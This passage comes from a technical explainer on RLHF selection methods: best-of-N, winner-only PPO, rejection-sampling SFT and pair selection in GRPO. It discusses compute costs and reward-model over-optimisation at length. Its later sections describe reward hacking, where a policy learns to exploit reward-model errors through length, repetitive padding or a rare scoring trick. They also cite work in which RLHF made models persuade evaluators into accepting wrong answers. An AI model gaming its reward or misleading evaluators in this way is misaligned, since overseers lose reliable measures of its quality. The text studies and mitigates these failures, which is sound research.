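They began by comparing the gradients of 16 responses to the same school mathematics problem. The gradients of two correct responses usually pointed in similar directions, as did those of two wrong ones, while the gradients of a correct and a wrong response tended to point in opposite directions. This may be partly because responses to the same problem share much of their wording, and opposite advantages would give that shared wording opposite gradients. Training on a correct and a wrong response together is still useful because the gradients from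 the shared wording largely cancel, leaving the difference between the right and wrong responses.

The fairest comparison with ordinary GRPO keeps the number of optimisation steps the same and trains on the full text of both responses:

| Task and model | Responses generated | Accuracy, training on all | Accuracy, training on two | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 75.7% | 76.8% | 2.12 |
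| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32 | 77.0% | 77.9% | 5.22 |
| MATH, Llama 3.2 3B | 8 | 45.3% | 46.1% | 1.12 |
| MATH, Llama 3.2 3B | 32 | 46.1% | 48.6% | 1.62 |
| Geo3K (geometry), Qwen3-VL 4B | 8 | 48.1% | 49.7% | 1.13 |
| Geo3K (geometry), Qwen3-VL 4B | 32 | 49.3% | 49.3% | 1.39 |

Training on two well-chosen responses was enough to match training on the full group. Whether it did better is less certain, because GRPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points between runs and the two-response figures have no error range.

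The paper's headline 6.08× speed-up on MATH depends on two further changes. Each update uses pairs from many more prompts, so going through the data takes fewer steps, and the model trains only on the first part of each response. Fewer steps can lower accuracy. With groups of 32 and training on two full responses, filling the batches this way lowered accuracy from 77.9% to 74.4% on GSM8K and from 48.6% to 45.0% on MATH.

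Zhao and colleagues also tested keeping randomly chosen responses from only one class, either correct or wrong. Accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH was lower than with one correct and one wrong response. Training on correct responses alone is the closest of these to winner-only training, but it gives the best response no credit for outscoring other correct ones.

They also varied which correct and wrong responses to keep on GSM8K, with 16 responses per prompt:

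| Correct response kept | Wrong response kept | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 76.8% | 248 |
| Shortest | Shortest | 76.6% | 159 |
| Longest | Longest | 75.5% | 297 |
| Longest | Shortest | 74.5% | 493 |
| Shortest | Longest | 39.8% | 117 |

Rewarding short correct answers while penalising long wrong ones trained the model to favour short answers, and accuracy collapsed. When both responses were short, length no longer distinguished the good example from the bad one. Winner-only PPO has no losing response to balance length this way, so if the reward model gives higher scores to responses of a certain length, selection and the update both push the actor towards that length.

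The two methods also weight their pairs differently. Zhao and colleagues calculate advantages from the full group before dropping responses. If 14 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +0.38 and each wrong one −2.65. These add up to zero over the whole group, but a pair of one correct and one wrong response adds up to −2.27. The update therefore mostly penalizes the rare wrong answer on easy prompts and reinforces the rare correct one on hard prompts.

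Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this recipe needs responses that are clearly right or wrong. A chat reward model only ranks responses, and the worst of four may still be acceptable.

### Supervised training on the selected response

Developers can also train on the best response with the ordinary SFT loss. This needs neither a critic nor a reference model during the update and is much simpler to run than PPO.

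With right-or-wrong rewards, the calculation from the last section shows how this differs from winner-only PPO. Let $p$ be the success rate and $q=1-p$. Suppose the program trains on one correct response per prompt and skips prompts where all four are wrong. While the responses are fresh, the average update is

$$\frac{1-q^4}{p}\,\nabla p=(1+q+q^2+q^3)\,\nabla p$$

This is the gradient of pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + pass@4/4. It includes pass@1, the ordinary single-response accuracy, which is missing from both versions of winner-only PPO. The multiplier is 3.7 at a success rate of 5% and 1.25 at 80%, so the harder prompt counts about three times as much as the easier one. In winner-only PPO, the harder prompt counts 14 or 319 times as much, depending on the critic. SFT on the winner should therefore do more than winner-only PPO to make an already good model reliable.

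A learned reward model always scores one response highest, even if all four are wrong. SFT then makes that wrong answer more likely, which lowers the multiplier to $1+q+q^2$. The multiplier is still positive, so training still makes correct answers more likely on average.

Training on every correct response instead of one per prompt gives an average update of $4\nabla p$, which equals the ordinary policy gradient for four responses. Dropping the wrong answers keeps the average direction the same but removes the baseline, so the updates are noisier and training never directly lowers the probability of a particular mistake.

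These results hold only for the first update on fresh responses. Rejection sampling usually generates a large set of responses, selects the best and makes many updates on them. The SFT loss has no probability ratio or clipping to account for how far the actor has moved since it generated the responses.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that training on correct responses alone performed nearly as well as GRPO and PPO on mathematics problems. Xiong and colleagues attributed most of GRPO's advantage to ignoring prompts on which every response was wrong, rather than to normalising rewards. These results fit the calculation above, since training on all correct responses follows the ordinary policy gradient on average.

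Developers can also run supervised training on selected responses first and PPO afterwards. For its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, Meta used only rejection sampling in the early rounds of RLHF, then applied PPO to a model already trained with rejection sampling. Selection affects only the supervised stage. PPO trains on the actor's responses without selecting among them, so its policy gradient remains valid and its critic learns to predict the rewards the actor ordinarily gets. This makes the sequence safer than selecting the best of four responses inside the PPO update.

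### Selecting at random as a control

A model trained on selected responses can improve for reasons unrelated to the selection. The natural control is to generate four responses, choose one at random and train on it in the same way.

This control matters most for supervised training. Training on the actor's own unselected responses should change nothing on average if sampling and training both use a temperature of 1, because the gradients of the log-probability cancel. However, programs often sample at a lower temperature and then train at 1. An actor that gives one answer with a probability of 70% and another with 30% will give the first answer 77% of the time at a temperature of 0.7. Fine-tuning on random samples would then move the actor from 70% towards 77% without using any reward. If the more common answer is usually right, accuracy rises, and a developer without a control might credit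 the reward model.

A control for winner-only PPO is to train on one of the four responses chosen at random. This gives the same average update as generating only one response, so ordinary PPO with one response per prompt can serve as the control and needs only about a quarter as much generated text. Winner-only PPO also needs to be compared with PPO on all four responses, which uses the same generated text. If it does better than PPO on one random response but not better than PPO on all four, selection helps, but a developer would still do better to train on all four.

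Both comparisons should use the same number of gradient steps and measure the quality of a single response as well as the best of four. Each run should train the critic on the same responses. Otherwise, the runs will differ in the critic's baseline as well as the selection rule.

Zhao and colleagues found that pairing a random correct response with a random wrong one gave accuracy within 0.2 points of that from the shortest pair. Choosing short responses therefore explains the shorter output but not the accuracy. The random choice in that experiment still used the correctness labels. Xu and colleagues tested random subsets that ignored the rewards, and those subsets did worse than the ones with the most varied scores.

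Lambert suggests repeating rejection-sampling experiments with a smaller actor as a control, to see whether selection makes up for weak responses or adds little because the responses are already good. He also notes that generating more responses helps only if the reward model can distinguish good answers from bad.

### Time and memory

The time saved by training on fewer responses depends on how much of each step goes to generation. Let $f$ be generation's share of the time when all four responses enter the update, and suppose the remaining time is proportional to the number of responses trained on. Keeping one response then speeds up training by a factor of

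$$\frac{1}{f+(1-f)/4}=\frac{4}{1+3f}$$

| Share of time spent on generation | Speed-up from training on one of four |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.04 |
| 83% | 1.15 |
| 50% | 1.60 |
| 20% | 2.50 |

The first row is close to what Ivison and colleagues measured with one response per prompt. If four responses take four times as long to generate as one, generation's share of the time stays the same and selection saves almost no time. If a program could generate four responses in the time of one, generation's share would fall to about 83%, as in the second row.

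Other systems spend much less of their time on generation. Zhao and colleagues used a fast generation library, short answers and a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. When they trained on two of 16 responses, total training time fell from 12,409 to 3,942 seconds for the same number of steps. Some of this saving came from shorter responses, but most must have come from smaller updates. On MATH, with eight responses per prompt and a larger model, the saving was only about 11%. A developer should therefore measure generation time before adopting selection to save compute.

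The formula is also slightly optimistic, because the reward model has to score all four responses whichever ones the program keeps. If the developer measures drift on all four, as winner-only PPO requires for an accurate estimate, the reference model has to process them all too. Only the work of updating the weights shrinks to a quarter, along with the critic's work if the critic trains on the winner alone.

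Selection does not remove any of PPO's four models from memory. In a common setup, a model in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser data, while a frozen model needs about 2. For four models with 7 billion parameters each, the total is:

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with or without selection | Actor, critic | Reference, reward | 252 GB |
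| GRPO or RLOO | Actor | Reference, reward | 140 GB |
| SFT on stored, selected responses | Actor | None | 112 GB |

Activations, the intermediate results stored while calculating gradients, take additional memory. This memory does grow with the number of responses processed together, so training on one response instead of four reduces it. Processing the responses in smaller groups and adding up the gradients before changing the weights also reduces it without dropping any responses, but takes longer. Xu and colleagues beat this method by a factor of 1.7 in their multi-GPU tests. If memory is the main constraint, replacing the critic with a group baseline saves 112 GB in this example and still lets the actor learn from all four responses.

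## When the reward model picks the wrong winner

Training relies on the reward model's scores whether it uses all four responses or only the best, and the highest of four scores tends to be too high. A response usually wins partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it.

### Why the winner's score is inflated

Each score can be modeled as true quality plus an error. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed across an actor's responses to one prompt, each with a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of four scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations, or 1.46 points, above the mean. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of this gain. On average, the winner is 0.73 points better than a typical response and overrated by another 0.73.

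Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors that average zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\bar q+(s-\bar q)\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

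Here $s$ is the score, $q$ the quality, $\bar q$ its average, and $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. With a quality variance of 1, best-of-four selection gives:

| Error variance | Better of two responses identified | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.25 | 85% | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 75% | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 65% | 2.30 | 0.46 |

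With a noisier reward model, selecting the best of four responses appears to work better but achieves less. Errors of this size are realistic. Coste and colleagues' reward models were 60% to 75% accurate on held-out comparisons, although some were trained on deliberately mislabelled data.

Under the rule, a score of 1.46 corresponds to a quality of 0.73 whether the response beat three others or was the only one generated. Selection only makes high scores more common. A developer could halve every score to get a realistic estimate of quality, but the same response would still score highest.

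### Errors that an actor can learn

The reward model's random errors make PPO's updates noisier, but they push the actor in different directions on different prompts, so they largely cancel over many prompts. A systematic error is tied to a recurring feature, such as length, so it pushes the actor the same way in every batch.

Gao and colleagues describe two ways a reward model can come to overrate length. Longer answers may really be better throughout the training data but stop being better at some greater length that the data doesn't cover. Or informative answers may tend to be long, so that adding uninformative words raises the score without improving the answer. They had seen trained models give very long answers when a short one would have been better.

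Selection is limited to responses the actor already produces, which limits the effect of such an error. In the earlier example, selection made responses about 31 tokens longer on average, and without training that gap stays the same however many requests the system answers. If PPO raises the actor's average length by those 31 tokens and the responses still vary as much as before, the next selection adds another 31.

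The same happens with rare flaws. Suppose 1% of an actor's responses contain a trick that always earns the top score, and that each round of training reproduces the previous round's winners exactly:

| Rounds of best-of-four selection and training | Responses with the trick |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 14.9% |
| 3 | 47.4% |
| 4 | 92.4% |

The speed is unrealistic for PPO, but the direction is right. Deployment without training stays in the second row.

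Best-of-four selection at most quadruples a response's probability, so it can at most quadruple the mean squared error of the scores and double the typical error. This growth of error with the square root of $N$, the number of responses sampled, is also central to the theory in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025). In the worked case, the typical error rises only from 1 to 1.13. The fourfold limit on probability doesn't apply to repeated PPO updates, which can make a response thousands of times as likely as it was at the start.

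### A large reward model in place of people

Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising but true quality stops rising with it. Measuring it with human judges is expensive because it takes a great many judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised responses against a proxy, using either best-of-n selection or PPO without a KL penalty, and checked the results with the gold model.

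In both cases, the gold score first rose and later fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they fitted the gain in gold score with two different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so their gold scores fell less. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

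The formulas also predict the point at which further optimization has erased the whole gain. With best-of-n, that point is at twice the distance of the peak, or four times its divergence. If the peak were at 2 nats, which takes about 19 responses, the gain would be gone at 8 nats, which takes about 8,100. With PPO, the point is at 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times its divergence.

PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and not all divergence affects quality, so the slower bend in PPO's curve doesn't show that it is safer. Suppose each response contains either "for example" or "for instance" once, and an actor that used to choose them equally often now always writes "for example". That change alone adds 0.69 nats of divergence, more than best-of-four selection does, and has no effect on how good the responses are. By contrast, a small, well-aimed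 change can alter behaviour a great deal with little divergence.

Gao and colleagues found the two methods much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score. PPO started with a larger gap between the scores but reached a higher peak gold score. KL divergence is still useful for comparing runs of the same method.

These experiments are from 2022 and used GPT-3 models. More importantly, a gold reward model can make the same mistakes as a proxy of similar design, and it can't show where the labels themselves differ from what people want.

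### Ensembles

An obvious remedy is to use several reward models. Coste and colleagues tested this with a 1.4-billion-parameter actor and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. They trained five proxy reward models on identical data, changing only the random initialisation of the output head and the order of the examples. In half the experiments, they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people.

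They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance between the models. The following scores are invented:

| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.70 |

One model's high score is enough for A to win on the mean. B wins under the other two rules because they give a response a lower score when the models' scores for it differ.

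Coste and colleagues tested selection from up to 12,500 responses per prompt, using a 44-million-parameter proxy reward model. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, while the two conservative rules did not.

In PPO, the conservative rules alone reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) eliminated it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. When the labels were noisy, responses from the actor trained with the variance rule earned a higher gold score than those from single-model PPO 63% of the time. The single-model actors had learned to write very long, repetitive answers. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one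 named it correctly and then repeated several times that it was a major hub.

Averaging five reward models helps much less if they make the same mistakes. In the worked case, five models with independent errors would raise the gain in quality from 0.73 to 0.94. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would rise only to 0.76. Models trained on the same comparisons will probably learn the same preference for length, and then the variance between their scores will not reveal it.

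Ensembles also take memory, about 56 GB for four extra reward models with 7 billion parameters each. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that uses less memory because three output heads share one model. In PPO, this version reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models.

### How much four responses can go wrong at deployment

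Four responses are very few by the standards of this research. Best-of-four selection causes a divergence of at most 0.64 nats, while Gao and colleagues extended their curve to about 10 nats. Coste and colleagues found over-optimisation hard to observe even at 12,500 responses until they added label noise. With a reasonable reward model, the main drawback of best-of-four at deployment is therefore that it inflates the score, and it is unlikely to lower quality.

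Khalaf and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, average true quality changes direction at most once as the number of responses grows. Depending on the reward model, it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, or fall from the start. A developer should therefore check that picking the best of four responses gives higher true quality than generating only one.

Their remedy, HedgeTune, uses both proxy and true scores to find where quality stops rising. They apply it to the number of responses and to a softer rule that picks each response with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda s)$. With $\lambda=1$, the running example's responses, which score 1.4, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.3, would be chosen 48%, 29%, 14% and 9% of the time. The softer rule relies less on the top score but gives up some of the gain.

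Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can get worse without limit as $n$ grows, because more responses bring more chances to find one that the reward model badly overrates. They propose a rule that rejects responses scoring below a threshold and accepts the others with a probability that rises linearly with their score above it. On school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as they generated more responses, while accuracy under their rule did not fall.

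The amount of preference data also limits the gain from picking the best of several responses. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) trained proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, the researchers chose the number of responses, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. The gain in gold score at that number grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Raising $M$ 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but for the smallest proxy they don't distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$.

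All three studies concern choosing or reweighting responses from a fixed model. None trains the actor, so they can't show how fast errors compound under PPO.

### Reward models built to withstand optimisation

Researchers have also changed the reward model itself and tested the result in both selection and training. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly use it to pick the best of several responses. They then fine-tune it to score those winners lower relative to a reference model's responses while still predicting the human comparisons correctly, so a winner keeps its high score only if the comparisons support it.

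On a summarisation dataset, best-of-n selection with the ordinary reward model produced summaries that beat human-written ones 32.0% of the time. The pessimistic reward model raised this to 39.2%. PPO also worked well with the pessimistic model without a KL penalty, even though the actor moved far from its starting point. If this holds more widely, much of the drift that a KL penalty prevents is harmless, and the penalty is a crude substitute for a reward model that doesn't overrate unfamiliar text. The evidence comes from summaries and film reviews, where the responses are short and the tasks are narrow.

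*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to be accurate on unfamiliar text. The model reads two responses together and predicts a token, A or B, for the better one. It first learns to generate pairs of responses, which requires no human labels, and then learns from human preferences. To score a single response, the program compares it with a reference response in both orders and averages the results.

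In a preliminary test, an ordinary reward model did better on data like its training data, and a generative one did better on different data. The full method, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was 11.0 points more accurate than an ordinary reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. Wang, Gan and colleagues also report gains from using it to rank responses and in RLHF. Better accuracy on unfamiliar responses matters in PPO because training keeps producing them, but a higher benchmark score alone doesn't show that a reward model will prevent over-optimisation. Among Coste and colleagues' single reward models, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to over-optimisation, while others with lower losses did.

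### What selection adds inside PPO

None of these studies trained PPO on only the best of four while tracking true quality, so what follows is inference. Winner-only PPO uses the winning response's score twice, to choose the response and to calculate its advantage. In the worked case, with a critic that predicts the actor's average score, the winner's advantage averages 1.46, and half of that is reward model error. A critic trained on winners learns to predict the inflated score, which PPO then subtracts, but PPO still favours the most overrated winners.

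When errors are random and normally distributed, this is no worse than ordinary PPO, where error also accounts for half of the variation in scores. Selection does more damage when the reward model is less reliable on some kinds of response than on others. Suppose an actor writes half its responses in a familiar style and half in an unfamiliar one. The two styles have the same average quality and average score, but the standard deviation of the scores is 1 for the familiar style and 2 for the unfamiliar one, and the extra spread is all error. The highest-scoring of four responses is then in the unfamiliar style 59% of the time.

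Ordinary PPO would not favour either style on average, because the reward model underrates the unfamiliar one as often as it overrates it. Winner-only PPO rarely trains on the underrated cases, so it would move the actor towards text that the reward model scores unreliably, and the next batch would contain more of it. Subtracting the variance between several reward models' scores counteracts this, provided that those scores differ for the unfamiliar style.

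Selecting among responses at deployment can make the problem worse if the system uses the same reward model that trained the actor. PPO has already made many of the responses that the reward model overrates common, and the system will keep selecting them.

### Safeguards and their limits

The easiest check is to score the winner with a second reward model that isn't used in selection or training. In the worked case, if the second model's errors were independent of the first's, the winner's measured gain would be 0.73, which is correct. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the measured gain would be 1.09. Training the second model from a different base model, on different comparisons, makes shared errors less likely.

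People should still judge a sample of the responses, although they can be misled too. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made models more persuasive and human evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. When an answer can be checked, evaluators need time and sources to check it.

Developers can detect a preference for length by comparing each winner's length with the average of its four candidates, and by tracking the actor's average response length during training. If the reward model favors length, winners will be consistently longer than average before the actor's responses have grown much. Neither measure shows whether the extra length is useful, so evaluators should also compare responses of similar length. Subtracting a penalty for each token counteracts the preference, but it also discourages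 necessary detail and doesn't correct other systematic errors, such as a preference for confident wording or bulleted lists.

A larger $\beta$ restrains good changes as well as bad ones, as the lower gold score at a coefficient of 0.2 shows. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

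The training reward model's score usually keeps rising even when quality falls, so early stopping needs a different measure. Developers can save the actor at regular intervals and keep the version that people or the second reward model rate highest. But choosing the best of twenty saved versions again means selecting on noisy scores, so the winning version's rating will be too high. Rating the chosen version's responses to a fresh set of prompts gives a fairer estimate.

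When the second model or human evaluators show that quality has stopped rising, a new reward model trained on comparisons of the current actor's responses can allow training to continue. Gao and colleagues estimate that covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. They assume that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances covered in each round sum to $d$. By this estimate, going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. New rounds reduce errors on unfamiliar responses, but the winner of each new group of four will still be somewhat overrated.
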